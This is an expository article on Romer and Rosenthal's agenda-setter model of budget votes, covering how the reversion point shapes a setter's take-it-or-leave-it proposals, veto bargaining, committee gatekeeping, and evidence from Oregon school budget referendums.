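# Agenda-setter power and the reversion point

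## Proposals, approval and what happens if no offer is accepted

Agenda-setter power is the bargaining advantage of a party that alone decides which proposal the others may accept or reject. The size of that advantage depends on the reversion point, the outcome that takes effect if the others accept no proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal combined these ideas in a model of local budget votes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978).

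Suppose a town's school superintendent drafts next year's budget and the residents vote on it. They cannot amend the draft or put a rival one on the ballot, and if a majority votes no, the schools close for the year. A resident who thinks the budget is a third too large must choose between that budget and no schools, and many residents who dislike the budget will vote for it.

In this town the superintendent is the agenda setter, or setter, and the residents are the responders (voters, where there is a vote). The draft budget is a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The reversion point, or fallback, is that the schools close. A resident's reversion payoff is what closed schools are worth to her. It is very low for a family with three young children and perhaps high for a retired couple who would save the tax. A resident's acceptance set contains every budget she would vote for rather than see the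 schools close. The superintendent needs a budget that is in enough residents' acceptance sets, and the decisive responder is the resident whose limit stops the superintendent from asking for more.

The surplus is how much more the parties receive in total from an agreement than from their reversion payoffs. Suppose that keeping the schools open on a modest budget makes residents $4 million a year better off, after tax, than closing them would, and makes the schools' staff $2 million a year better off. The surplus is then $6 million a year. A budget with higher salaries moves part of the residents' gain to the staff, but it can still pass because residents who keep even a little of their gain are better off than they would be if the schools closed.

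The reversion point can differ from the status quo, which is the arrangement in force before bargaining starts. In the town, the schools are open today, but a no vote closes them. Similarly, if a legislature fails to renew a law with an expiry date, the law lapses, however long it has been on the books.

Public budgets contain both kinds of rule. Bowen, Chen and colleagues explain in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* that mandatory spending stays in effect until someone changes the law, so the status quo is also the fallback. Discretionary spending is appropriated periodically and stops without a new agreement. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) describes mandatory spending as more complex to restrict, partly because Congress need not decide on it every year. According to Good Authority's *Government shutdowns are the worst kind of budgetary reversion*, failed budget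 talks leave programmes with $0 in the United States, while in many other countries last year's budget carries on. Some of those countries hold new elections if the parties miss a deadline, and spending continues at the old level in the meantime.

In this literature, "status quo" and "reversion point" both refer to what happens after a no vote, whether or not that resembles what came before. Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 paper uses "status quo" for this fallback, giving zero expenditure and the previous year's expenditure as examples. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), uses "reversion point" in a section heading.

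### The median voter, when anyone may propose

The account of majority voting that Romer and Rosenthal wrote against has no setter in it. It begins with an assumption about what voters want. Put the options on a line, say school budgets from zero upwards. A voter has single-peaked preferences if she likes one point on the line best and likes the others less and less as they move away from it in either direction. A resident whose favourite budget is $10 million prefers $12 million to $15 million, and $8 million to $5 million. (The assumption leaves open how she ranks $8 million against $12 million.)

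Not everyone's preferences are single-peaked. A parent who would pay for a private school unless the public one were excellent might prefer either a large budget or a very small one to a medium-sized budget. Romer and Rosenthal therefore expect single-peaked preferences over school budgets mainly where there are few private or parochial schools.

If preferences are single-peaked, no option beats the median voter's favorite in a two-way vote. *The Median Voter Model* (Congleton, 2002) illustrates this with three people choosing where to have lunch. Al wants to spend $5, Bob $10 and Charlie $20, and each prefers a restaurant whose price is closer to his own figure. Bob is the median voter, since one person wants to spend more than he does and one wants to spend less. His $10 restaurant beats Charlie's $20 one because Al votes with him, and it beats Al's $5 one because Charlie does. No restaurant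 at any other price would beat it either, so voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner.

When proposals compete openly, the median voter's favourite wins. The Scottish economist Duncan Black set out this median voter result in 1948. Romer and Rosenthal also credit Howard Bowen (1943), who examined voting over how much of a social good to supply in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*. Congleton finds no clear statement of the result before the middle of the twentieth century, although Condorcet had noticed the pivotal voter in 1785.

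The median voter theorem needs more than single-peaked preferences. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, gives two institutional conditions. The group always votes on one option against another, and any member can propose any alternative at any time. This open agenda matters because somebody has to propose Bob's restaurant. If nobody else does, Bob will, and once it is proposed, no alternative can beat it. Black did not examine who makes the proposals. The forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces the passage in which he wrote, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions".

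In elections, competition between candidates has the same effect as an open agenda. If two candidates care only about winning and voters choose whichever is closer to their own view, the candidate nearer the median voter wins, so both have reason to move towards the middle. Romer and Rosenthal did not dispute this logic, but they objected that economists usually assumed such competition without modelling it, and that many public spending decisions are not made that way.

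A median voter doesn't always exist. In Congleton's example, Al ranks three policies III, II, I, Bob ranks them I, III, II, and Cathy ranks them II, I, III. One majority prefers III to II, another II to I, and a third I to III, so majority voting cycles. This can't happen when the options lie on one line and voters' preferences are single-peaked. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's conclusion does not carry over to choices that differ along several dimensions, and Aldrich calls the conditions for a stable winner in such cases extremely restrictive. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since Congleton cites work in which a single dimension accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of recorded votes in the US Congress. In any case, the options for the size of one budget naturally fall on a line.

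### Niskanen's bureau and Romer and Rosenthal's setter

The other ingredient of the 1978 model came from the study of bureaucracy. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, asked what a government bureau would do if its head tried to maximise its total budget. He thought this assumption was a fair approximation even for public-spirited officials, because salary, reputation, power and the ability to change things all tend to grow with the budget. He also thought economists had neglected the way bureaus exchange a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, whereas firms sell by the unit and let customers decide how many to buy. This gives a bureau the same power as a monopoly that offers its customers all or nothing.

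Niskanen compared different kinds of organisation facing the same demand and costs. A competitive industry produces 100 units and leaves consumers with a surplus of 5,000, meaning that the output is worth 5,000 more to them than they pay for it. A private monopoly produces 50 units and leaves them a surplus of 1,250. The budget-maximising bureau produces about 167 units and leaves them no surplus. It makes no profit, and the remaining gain goes to the suppliers of its labour and materials. Consumers are no better off than if the bureau did not exist, so the example implicitly treats no budget and no output as the fallback.

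His theory has had a mixed reception. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, objected that the result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, charging its sponsor the most it would pay for each unit. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) checked two sets of the theory's predictions, on demand for public services and for public employees, against existing empirical research and found support for neither. Both criticisms concern a bureau facing a legislature that may have other ways to resist. They are weaker where the law makes the offer all-or-nothing, as in a referendum on a single budget.

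Romer and Rosenthal studied that legal setting. In their model, a bureau or committee proposes the coming period's spending, residents vote yes or no, and a reversion rule determines what happens if the proposal fails. They cite a count of 22 American states that required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. The law generally fixes the reversion rule, and the setter has no say in it.

Unlike in Black's committee, only one member, the agenda setter, can make proposals. Under an open agenda, the median voter can reject a budget she finds too large because a better one will be proposed later. With a single setter, rejecting it brings the fallback instead of her favourite. Suppose that only Charlie may name a restaurant, and that the group goes to the $5 place if the others turn him down. Bob's $10 restaurant never comes to a vote unless Charlie names it. Charlie's power is still limited.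 In Congleton's example, Al and Bob both prefer the $5 restaurant to a $16 one, so they would vote down a $16 proposal. If the alternative were no lunch at all, Bob might well accept it.

The fallback therefore matters more under a setter than under open competition, where the median voter's favourite is going to win anyway. Once competing proposals are barred, the fallback is voters' only alternative to the setter's proposal.

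Like Niskanen, Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget she can get. A school superintendent may want this because she believes more schooling is good for the town, because she enjoys running a large organisation, or both, and the model treats these motives alike. The assumption is harder to defend for an elected school board, because voters can remove a board that asks for too much. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that because campaigning takes time and money, the people who run may be mostly those who care a great deal about schools. They present no evidence for this, but their analysis does not depend on it, because the setter can equally be the person or group with the highest preferred budget.

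For simplicity, the model also assumes that there is one vote, everyone turns out, the setter knows what the voters want, and voters make no deals with one another. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that this puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. He says that anyone who wants a prediction has to specify the preferences of setters and voters, the rules, the information each side has, and how voters decide.

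### Reasoning from the last step

Game theorists work out what a setter will propose by reasoning backwards. They start with the last decision and establish what the person making it would do in each situation she might face. They then move to the decision before it, treating those later choices as known. The superintendent first works out which budgets a majority of voters would pass if the alternative were closed schools, then proposes the one she likes best.

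Voters can look ahead too. A myopic voter judges a proposal by its immediate content, while a sophisticated voter (the voting theorist Robin Farquharson's term) judges it by the final outcome it will lead to. If the superintendent can come back in June with a smaller budget, a myopic resident compares the May budget with closed schools, while a sophisticated one compares it with what she expects to pass in June.

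When there is only one vote and a rejection takes effect immediately, both residents vote the same way, so the 1978 model did not need the distinction. The distinction matters when the setter can make several proposals in a row. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study this situation with sophisticated voters in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*.

The same structure can arise without a vote. When two states negotiate over territory under threat of war, one may be able to make a final demand, and the other must concede or fight. War is then the fallback, and each side's reversion payoff is what it expects to gain from fighting, minus the losses and expense of war. No statute fixes that payoff, and a state can try to improve its own by arming or finding allies. A language-model agent, a large language model that acts for a user or an organisation, can face the same kind of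 choice when a seller's agent makes a single offer that it must accept or reject. Its fallback might be another shop, a later purchase or no purchase at all, and the marketplace's designer may decide which agent makes the offer. As with the school budget, one can ask in both settings who proposes and what follows a refusal, but establishing whether states or language models respond as the voters in the model do requires separate evidence.

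## How a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal captures the surplus

In this model, the possible school budgets lie on a line, and one voter's decision settles the vote. Her favourite budget is m, and she dislikes a budget above m as much as one the same distance below it. The setter's favourite budget, s, is larger than m. If the voter rejects the setter's proposal, the reversion point q takes effect.

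If the reversion budget q is below the voter's favourite budget m, rejecting a proposal leaves her m − q short of her favourite. She therefore accepts any budget within m − q of m, which gives a range from q to m + (m − q), or 2m − q. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) contains the same rule for a fallback of 0, where a fully informed veto player accepts a positive proposal only if it is closer to his favourite policy than 0 is.

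The setter now proposes the budget she likes best from this set. This is the smaller of s, her own favourite, and 2m − q, the most the voter will accept.

If q lies between m and s, the budget stays at q, because the voter would reject a larger budget as further from m and the setter doesn't want a smaller one. If q is above s, both want a budget smaller than q. The setter proposes s, and the voter accepts because s is closer to m than q is.

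Here are the results for a voter whose favourite is 50 and a setter whose favourite is 100.

| Reversion point | Budgets the voter accepts | Final budget | Voter's distance from 50 under the fallback | Voter's distance from 50 under the final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 (no change) | 10 | 10 |

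Under an open agenda, the budget would be 50 in every row. With a setter, lowering the fallback from 40 to 20 raises the final budget from 60 to 80. The voter is no better off with the budget she accepts than with the fallback, so the setter captures the whole gain from agreement. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) uses this as its full-information benchmark, in which the setter extracts all the surplus from the decisive voter and she gets only her status quo payoff.

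The voter is indifferent at 2m − q, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that she then votes yes. They call the assumption arbitrary and unimportant. If she voted no, the setter could propose very slightly less and get her vote.

The voter keeps part of the gain when the setter's favourite budget is below the most the voter would accept. Suppose the setter's favourite is 70, the voter's is 50, and the fallback is 0. The voter would accept up to 100, but the setter proposes 70 because that is what she wants. The voter ends up 20 away from the voter's own favourite instead of 50.

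One voter can represent a whole electorate. Suppose five residents have favourite budgets of 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90, each dislikes going over or under their favourite equally, and the fallback is 20. The most they will accept is 40, 60, 80, 120 and 160 respectively. A budget of 80 gets three votes and a budget of 81 gets two, so the median voter is decisive. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) makes the same simplification by treating its single veto player as the median member of a committee when the proposer learns only whether a proposal passed.

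### Power without rejections

The setter in this model never loses a vote, because she knows exactly what will pass. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) applies this to the US presidential veto. Suppose Congress wants 100, the president wants 50 and current policy is 20. If the president had no veto, Congress would enact 100. Because he has one, Congress sends him a bill for 80, which he signs. His veto power has moved policy by 20 although he has vetoed nothing, so one can't judge how much power a veto gives by counting vetoes.

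Congress can also override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. Cameron and McCarty therefore treat the legislator whose vote would complete the two-thirds as another possible responder. Suppose the president's favourite policy is 30, this legislator's is 40, and current policy is 20. The president would accept at most 40 and the legislator at most 60. Congress needs only one of them, so it proposes 60. The president gains nothing by vetoing the bill, because the legislator's vote would complete the override.

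A veto also helps a president cut spending more than it helps him raise it. If the president wants 70, Congress wants 40 and the fallback is 20, Congress proposes 40. The president accepts because he prefers 40 to 20 and can't make a proposal of his own. Cameron and McCarty cite a statistical analysis of US appropriations by Kiewiet and McCubbins (1988), which found that the veto gives presidents strong power when they want to cut budgets and much less when they want to increase them.

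### Why a worse fallback leads to a larger budget

Romer and Rosenthal's model is more general than the example on a line. Each voter cares about the public service and the money she has left after tax. More spending improves the service but raises her taxes, and under their assumptions about tastes and taxes this gives her single-peaked preferences over budgets. She still has a largest acceptable budget, but it depends on how quickly her satisfaction falls on each side of her favourite budget. The setter looks for the largest budget that at least half the voters will accept.

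Their Proposition 1 compares two fallbacks where every voter likes one at least as much as the other and at least one voter strictly prefers it. If the setter can improve on both fallbacks, she gets at least as large a budget under the worse one as under the better one.

A worse fallback lets the setter pass a budget at least as large, because it enlarges the set of budgets each voter will accept. Suppose a budget of 90 passes under the better fallback. Everyone who votes for it would also vote for it when the alternative is worse, so the setter can get at least 90 under the worse fallback too.

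This argument depends only on how voters rank the fallbacks, not on what the fallbacks cost. But voters often rank them differently. Between fallback budgets of 20 and 40, a resident who wants almost no school spending prefers 20, while a parent who wants high spending prefers 40. Proposition 2 covers this case, assuming that both fallbacks are below the median voter's favourite budget and that the same tax rule pays for the fallback and for any new proposal. Under these assumptions, the lower fallback leads to an approved budget at least as large as the higher one does.

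A resident who votes for 70 when the fallback is 40 will also vote for 70 when the fallback is 20. Her preferences have a single peak and she prefers 70 to 40, so her favourite must be above 40, and she likes 20 even less than 40. The setter therefore keeps all her supporters when the fallback drops from 40 to 20. She may also gain new ones, such as a resident whose favourite is 50 and who would reject 70 against 40 but accept it against 20. A resident who wants almost no spending votes against 70 either way.

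If the fallback equals or exceeds the median voter's favourite budget, no larger budget can win a majority, so the setter keeps the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal extend the second proposition to fallbacks with a different tax rule from the proposal's, under two conditions. The lower fallback must leave every voter at least as much money as the proposal's rule would at the same level of spending. Moving from the lower fallback to the higher one must also cost no voter more than it would under the proposal's rule.

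### Replacing an old bridge

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate these results with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The department must destroy the old bridge to build the new one, which a special tax would fund. If voters reject the department's proposal, they keep the old bridge. The department wants to spend as much as possible and needs the votes of two of the three voters.

Their diagram has curves but no numbers, so the figures here are hypothetical, but they give the same pattern. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would most like new bridges costing $16 million, $24 million and $32 million respectively, and each gives her favourite 12 points. For a new bridge that costs more or less than her favourite, voter 1 takes off one point for every $4 million of difference, voter 2 for every $3 million, and voter 3 for every $1 million. All three give the old bridge the same score.

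| Score of the old bridge | Most voter 1 accepts ($m) | Most voter 2 accepts ($m) | Most voter 3 accepts ($m) | Approved spending ($m) | Decisive voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 60 | 44 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 40 | 42 | 38 | 40 | 1 |
| 7 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 37 | 3 |
| 9 | 28 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 22 | 28.5 | 33.5 | 22 | 1 |
| 11 | 20 | 27 | 33 | none | none |

As the old bridge improves, approved spending falls, as Proposition 1 implies. When the old bridge is worthless to everyone, voters 1 and 2 approve $60 million. All three voters would prefer a $32 million bridge, but only the department can propose one. Romer and Rosenthal's diagram also shows that if the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project that they would all like to be smaller.

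The decisive voter changes in the order 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, as in the original diagram. Voter 3 wants the most expensive bridge but is also the quickest to turn against one that is too expensive. Her limit is the lowest of the three when the old bridge is worth nothing and the highest at a score of 9. The voter with the median favourite is decisive in only some of the rows. Niskanen gave the critical role to the group with middling demand, which Romer and Rosenthal call misleading. The median voter is always decisive among the five residents above because their preferences are symmetric and equally steep.

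Between scores of 9 and 10.5, approved spending drops from $33 million to $22 million. At 10.5, voter 3 likes the old bridge well enough to reject anything below $30.5 million, and voter 2 won't go above $28.5 million, so no proposal can satisfy both. The department then needs the votes of voters 1 and 2, who can agree on at most $22 million. Such jumps happen because there are only three voters. In a large electorate, approved spending would usually change almost smoothly.

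When a setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the condition of the old bridge affects the size of its replacement. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, it affects only whether to build, because any new bridge destroys the old one and that loss is the same whether the new bridge costs $20 million or $60 million.

The result also depends on how much the setter wants to spend. If voter 3 controlled the agenda instead, she would propose her favourite, $32 million, in the first four rows, where it would pass because even a larger amount could. At a score of 10.5 she would keep the old bridge, because neither of the others would accept a replacement she prefers to it.

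Romer and Rosenthal also see an advantage in having a setter because the group always reaches a decision. Suppose the old bridge scores 10.5 and anyone may propose a replacement. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a $20 million bridge to the old one, and voters 2 and 3 prefer a $24 million bridge to the $20 million one. But voters 1 and 3 prefer the old bridge to the $24 million one, so majority voting cycles. This can happen even though preferences over new bridges are single-peaked, because the old bridge is not a point on the same spending scale. When the department controls the proposal, there is one vote and spending is $22 million. This is a real advantage, but it comes with a large drawback if the group gets a $60 million bridge nobody wanted.

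### When voters gain from a tax they did not approve

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from the same reasoning that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without their approval than if she needs their approval for all of it. They call this result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical".

In the earlier example, the median voter wants a budget of 50 and the school board wants 100. If the board must ask for every dollar, rejection means a budget of 0 and the board gets 100. If it can levy 40 without a vote, the most it can get is 60, because the median voter would rather keep 40 than accept anything higher. Every resident whose favourite budget is below 80 is closer to 60 than to 100, and so is better off if she dislikes distance equally in both directions. A power to levy 50 would be even better for the median voter, because the budget would then be exactly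 50. Taxing power beyond 50 hurts her, since the board keeps whatever it can levy.

Where residents badly want some spending, requiring a vote on every tax gives the setter a threat, because rejecting all the tax also means rejecting all the spending. The requirement may therefore protect taxpayers less than it appears to. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this on school districts in Oregon, where the amount a board could levy without a vote varied widely.

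Romer and Rosenthal applied the same idea, more tentatively, to the US federal budget. Congress was then considering the Government Economy and Spending Reform Act of 1976, a bill that would have required it to review programmes from zero and reauthorise them at least every five years. Most critics accepted the aim of eliminating wasteful and outdated programmes but worried about the work involved and about leaving activities such as national defence without a budget during a review. Romer and Rosenthal added the objection that starting from zero could increase spending on programmes a majority wanted to keep.

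Two programmes show when this would happen. In each, the agency wants 100 and controls the proposal. The decisive legislator wants to spend 50 on the first programme, which received 40 last year. The agency gets 60 if the fallback is last year's budget and 100 if it is 0. The legislator wants to spend only 5 on the second programme, which received 30 last year. If the fallback is last year's budget, the agency keeps 30, because she would accept nothing larger. If it is 0, she will accept at most 10. Changing the fallback from last year's budget to 0 therefore increases spending on the popular programme and cuts spending on the one that has outlived its support.

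The warning applies only if agencies keep control of the agenda. Legislators, unlike voters in a referendum, can usually amend a budget or write their own. Romer and Rosenthal say that they are going beyond their formal model here. They think the danger is greatest when congressional committees stop scrutinising budgets carefully because the reviews overwhelm them or a crisis distracts them. They conclude that, for important programmes under agency control, a fallback above zero would restrain spending better than a fallback of zero.

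### Dividing 100 units

The setter and the voter share some interests on the budget line. Both prefer 50 to 0, for instance. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) contrast this kind of bargaining with "dividing a dollar", where every unit one party receives is unavailable to the others.

Suppose A, B and C can divide 100 units, and A alone may propose how. Without an agreement, A gets 20, B gets 10 and C gets 30. These reversion payoffs add up to 60, so the surplus is 40.

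| | No agreement | Everyone must accept | A needs one other vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (setter) | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 100 | 100 |

If everyone must accept, A has to give B at least 10 and C at least 30. A offers exactly that and keeps 60, which is A's own reversion payoff of 20 plus the whole surplus of 40. B and C accept because they would get no more by refusing. (As before, a party that is indifferent accepts.)

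If A needs only one other vote, A seeks the one that requires the smaller offer. B will vote yes for 10 and C for 30, so A offers B 10, offers C nothing and keeps 90. C votes no but is outvoted. A gains 70 compared with no agreement, which is 30 more than the surplus of 40. That 30 comes from C, who gets nothing instead of the fallback of 30.

C might try to avoid this by promising to support A for 5, but the promise is not credible. If A offered C 5 and B nothing, B would vote no, and C could then get 30 by voting no as well. Because C has the better fallback, A would have to offer C more than B, so A seeks B's vote instead. A better fallback protects a responder only if the setter needs that responder's consent. If B's reversion payoff rose from 10 to 35, for example, A would offer C 30 and B would get nothing.

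### The power to make no proposal

When the fallback was 60, the setter did best by leaving the budget unchanged. She needs no special power to do this in a one-shot referendum, because even if the law forced her to hold a vote, she could propose 100, lose, and keep 60.

A committee can't make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal in a legislature where other members can amend whatever comes to the floor. It may still have gatekeeping power, meaning that it can keep a matter from coming to a vote. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast 1987) treats this as a veto exercised in advance, a defensive power that a committee can use to block a change but not to control what the legislature does once debate begins. Denzau and Mackay (1983) had shown that a committee can end up worse off by bringing a bill forward.

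Suppose a committee's favourite policy is 30, the legislature's median member wants 50, and current policy is 20. Under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, the committee proposes 30 and the median member accepts it. Under an open rule, which allows amendments, a majority would amend the bill to 50. The committee prefers 20, which is 10 away from its favourite, to 50, which is 20 away, so it never brings the bill forward. Policy stays at 20, although both the committee and the median member would prefer 30.

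If the committee can also kill the amended bill at the end, it will accept only a figure from 20 to 40, so a majority that looks ahead votes down an amendment to 50 and settles for 40. The committee is now the responder, and the floor majority gets the highest figure the committee will accept. Shepsle and Weingast argue that US congressional committees get this second veto in conference, where delegates from the House and Senate agree on a single text. Most delegates come from the committees that handled the bill, and each chamber must then accept or reject the text without amending it. The delegates can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal even if the original bill was open to amendment. Shepsle and Weingast add that legislatures rarely forbid all changes to committee proposals, so the one-shot model fits a referendum better than an ordinary floor debate.

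### Assumptions behind the result

The conclusion that a setter captures the decisive responder's whole gain depends on several conditions:

- Only the setter can make a proposal, and nobody can amend it.
- There is one proposal, and the fallback follows if it fails. A chance to try again need not change the result: Cameron and McCarty report that in the veto model with full information, repeated offers lead to the same outcome as a single one. If the setter is unsure what a voter will accept, however, the voter may reject a large budget in the hope of a smaller one.
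- The setter can't change the fallback, and voters believe it will happen. If residents expect the state to rescue a closed school with a budget of 40, their real fallback is 40 rather than 0, and the most they will approve falls from 100 to 60.
- The setter knows what each voter will accept and who will vote. A setter who is unsure may have to compromise, and Kartik and colleagues find conditions under which hidden preferences largely cancel the setter's advantage.
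- Voters care only about the outcome. A resident who would rather close the schools than reward a greedy superintendent has a lower limit than the formula gives her.
- Voters make no binding deals with each other. If B and C could commit themselves to vote together, A would have to give them at least 40 between them, and could keep no more than 60.
- For Proposition 2, preferences are single-peaked. A parent who would pay for a private school unless the public one were excellent may vote for a budget of 80 when the fallback is 30 and against it when the fallback is 0, because closing the public school would save her the tax. Lowering the fallback then loses the setter a vote. Proposition 1 escapes this problem, since it compares only fallbacks that no two voters rank in opposite ways.

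## Evidence from school budget votes in Oregon

School budget votes in Oregon came close to the conditions of the one-vote model. The fallback was the amount that the state constitution let a school board levy without a vote, so the board could not change it. Slightly simplified, Romer and Rosenthal's formula for this limit in year t is

base × 1.06^(t − 1916),

where the base depends on what the district spent in 1916 and so varies widely between districts.

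A base that grows 6 per cent a year is about 25 times as large in 1971 as in 1916. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 students in 1971. One was a farming village that levied $2,000 in 1916, so its board can now levy about $49 per student without a vote. The other was already a town and levied $20,000, so its board can levy about $493 per student. If the two boards propose different budgets, and their residents have similar incomes and tax bills, the difference in fallback is a plausible reason.

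According to the Oregon Supreme Court opinion in *School Dist. 1, Mult. Co. v. Bingham* (Latourette, 1955), voters could permanently raise the limit after 1952 by approving a new tax base, so the limit did not depend only on 1916. Extra taxes approved for a single year never raised it. Voters in one Multnomah County district raised their tax base from $7.4 million to $12.7 million in 1954. Some districts may therefore have had high fallbacks because their residents liked spending on schools. This would tend to hide the model's predicted effect, which is that a higher fallback leads to a smaller budget.

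### The threat of closed schools

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They first estimated how much residents would want to spend, using family income, students per family, and the tax a typical household would pay for another dollar per student. They then tested whether the fallback explained any of the remaining differences between proposals.

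They expected a board's threat to be strongest where the fallback was too small to open the schools. In that case, a parent has little reason to care whether the fallback is $50 or $150 per student, because the schools close either way. The threshold that best fitted the data was about $211 per student, compared with an average proposal of $957. Boards with fallbacks just below the threshold proposed about 14 per cent more than boards with fallbacks just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 per cent, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

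Above the threshold, a 10 per cent higher fallback was associated with a proposal nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas the simple model predicts a lower one. On these estimates, a board with a fallback of about $430 per student proposed as much as a board whose schools would close if voters rejected the budget.

Ladha and colleagues note that the theory does not predict the direction of this relationship when turnout is uncertain. A higher fallback makes voters harder to persuade, but it also makes defeat less damaging for the board, which can then risk a larger proposal. Districts with higher fallbacks may also simply have had residents who wanted to spend more. Either way, the 1971 votes support the prediction about closure better than a steady relationship between fallback and spending.

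### Voters who seemed not to notice state aid

Oregon also gave each district a fixed grant per student, averaging $229. Voters who knew about it should have approved less local tax, because the state was already paying part of the schools' costs. Ladha and colleagues estimated the share of the grant that voters overlooked, where 0 means they took all of it into account and 1 means they ignored it. The estimate was 0.975, and the data were consistent with 1.

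Suppose residents are willing to spend $728 per student in total. If they know that the state will provide $229, they should approve about $499 in local money, but if they don't know, they approve $728 and the district spends $957. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the grant sticks to the school budget instead of reducing local taxes. By this estimate, state aid raised proposed spending by roughly 30 per cent.

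A board also benefits when voters don't know about state aid, because the fallback then looks worse to them. The aid arrives even if the budget fails, so a district with a local fallback of $100 per student would have about $329. Voters who overlook the aid see only $100, which is below the threshold. Ladha and colleagues calculate that nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had counted the aid.

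The $211 figure is therefore better understood as the point at which voters' behaviour changed, given the statistical model's assumptions about what they knew, than as the actual cost of opening a school. If it were the actual cost, state aid alone would have kept schools open in the average district, yet some Oregon districts closed their schools for months after losing votes.

Ladha and colleagues inferred that voters were ignorant from the fact that spending rose almost dollar for dollar with aid, without asking voters what they knew. Other causes could produce the same pattern. By contrast, Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, analysed Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost one for one. Perhaps voters had become better informed. The Oregon Legislative Revenue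 Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985) reports that legislators had changed the required explanations on levy ballots at almost every session for 15 years. But the two studies cover different districts and years, so one can't tell whether the ballot changes explain the different results.

### Narrow votes

If a board knows exactly what voters will accept, its budget should pass with just over half the vote. A board that proposed the median voter's favourite budget would usually win more easily. Of the five residents in the previous section's example, four would vote for the median favourite of 50, but only three for the setter's choice of 80. A large majority therefore suggests that the board could have asked for more.

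In the 1971 votes, the average yes share on the first attempt was 53.5 per cent, which fits the agenda-setter model. But the results varied widely, and if the shares were normally distributed, about two-thirds would fall between 44 and 62 per cent. Of the 111 districts, 42 lost, although the model implies that a fully informed board never would.

Ladha and colleagues attribute part of this variation to boards misjudging their voters. They found, as expected, that boards got fewer yes votes when they asked for too much. They estimate that asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected yes share on the first vote from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent. Typical errors were about this size or a little smaller. Romer and Rosenthal had earlier found that district characteristics such as income did not directly explain the vote, as one would expect if boards had already taken those characteristics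 into account when choosing their budgets.

### Trying again after a defeat

Oregon boards could hold up to six votes on the 1971–72 budget. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979) predict that boards will start high and ask for less after each defeat. In their model, chance determines who turns out, and voters judge each proposal without considering whether another will follow. Suppose a superintendent thinks a budget of 100 has a 50 per cent chance of passing and a budget of 80 has a 90 per cent chance, and the budget will be 20 if no proposal passes. If there is only one vote, she proposes 80, which gives an average budget of 74, compared with 60 if she proposes 100. If there are two votes, she does better by proposing 100 first, then 80 if that fails. This gives an average of 87,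 compared with about 79 if she proposes 80 both times.

The boards in the 1971 data mostly didn't do this. Of the 42 that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only ten of them cut the budget by more than 2 per cent. The average proposal in these districts fell from $985 per student to $973. In the 17 districts that went to a third vote, it fell from $953 to $949.

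Boards did not clearly learn from the size of a defeat either. A board that loses heavily has more reason to cut its budget than one that loses by a few votes. Ladha and colleagues estimated this adjustment at 0.22 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full), with an equally large standard error. They could have missed some learning because the sample was so small, but they doubted that more data would reveal much.

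Changes in turnout may explain why boards were reluctant to cut. Ladha and colleagues cite a survey by Daniel Rubinfeld (1977) of a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged. More women with school-age children voted the second time, and they tended to vote yes. Romer and Rosenthal had found, in a larger sample, that turnout was higher when a budget passed than at the first vote. In some Oregon districts the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, which suggests that some people switched sides as school closure came nearer. A board that expects such shifts has reason to propose the same budget again. But the 1979 model assumes that turnout does not shift like this, and it does not include voters who vote no early because they expect another chance.

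According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985), after losing earlier votes that year, the school board in the town of Sandy cut $114,000 from its budget and warned that the schools would close if the levy failed. The levy failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later. The board then put the same request back on the ballot. The mayor said many residents couldn't afford the tax, and some parents said voting no was their only way to object to what the schools taught. The model leaves out votes cast partly in protest.

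### Large districts

Some school boards may fit the description of a budget-maximising setter better than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied spending and votes in 544 New York districts in 1975–76, of which 142 lost their first vote. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

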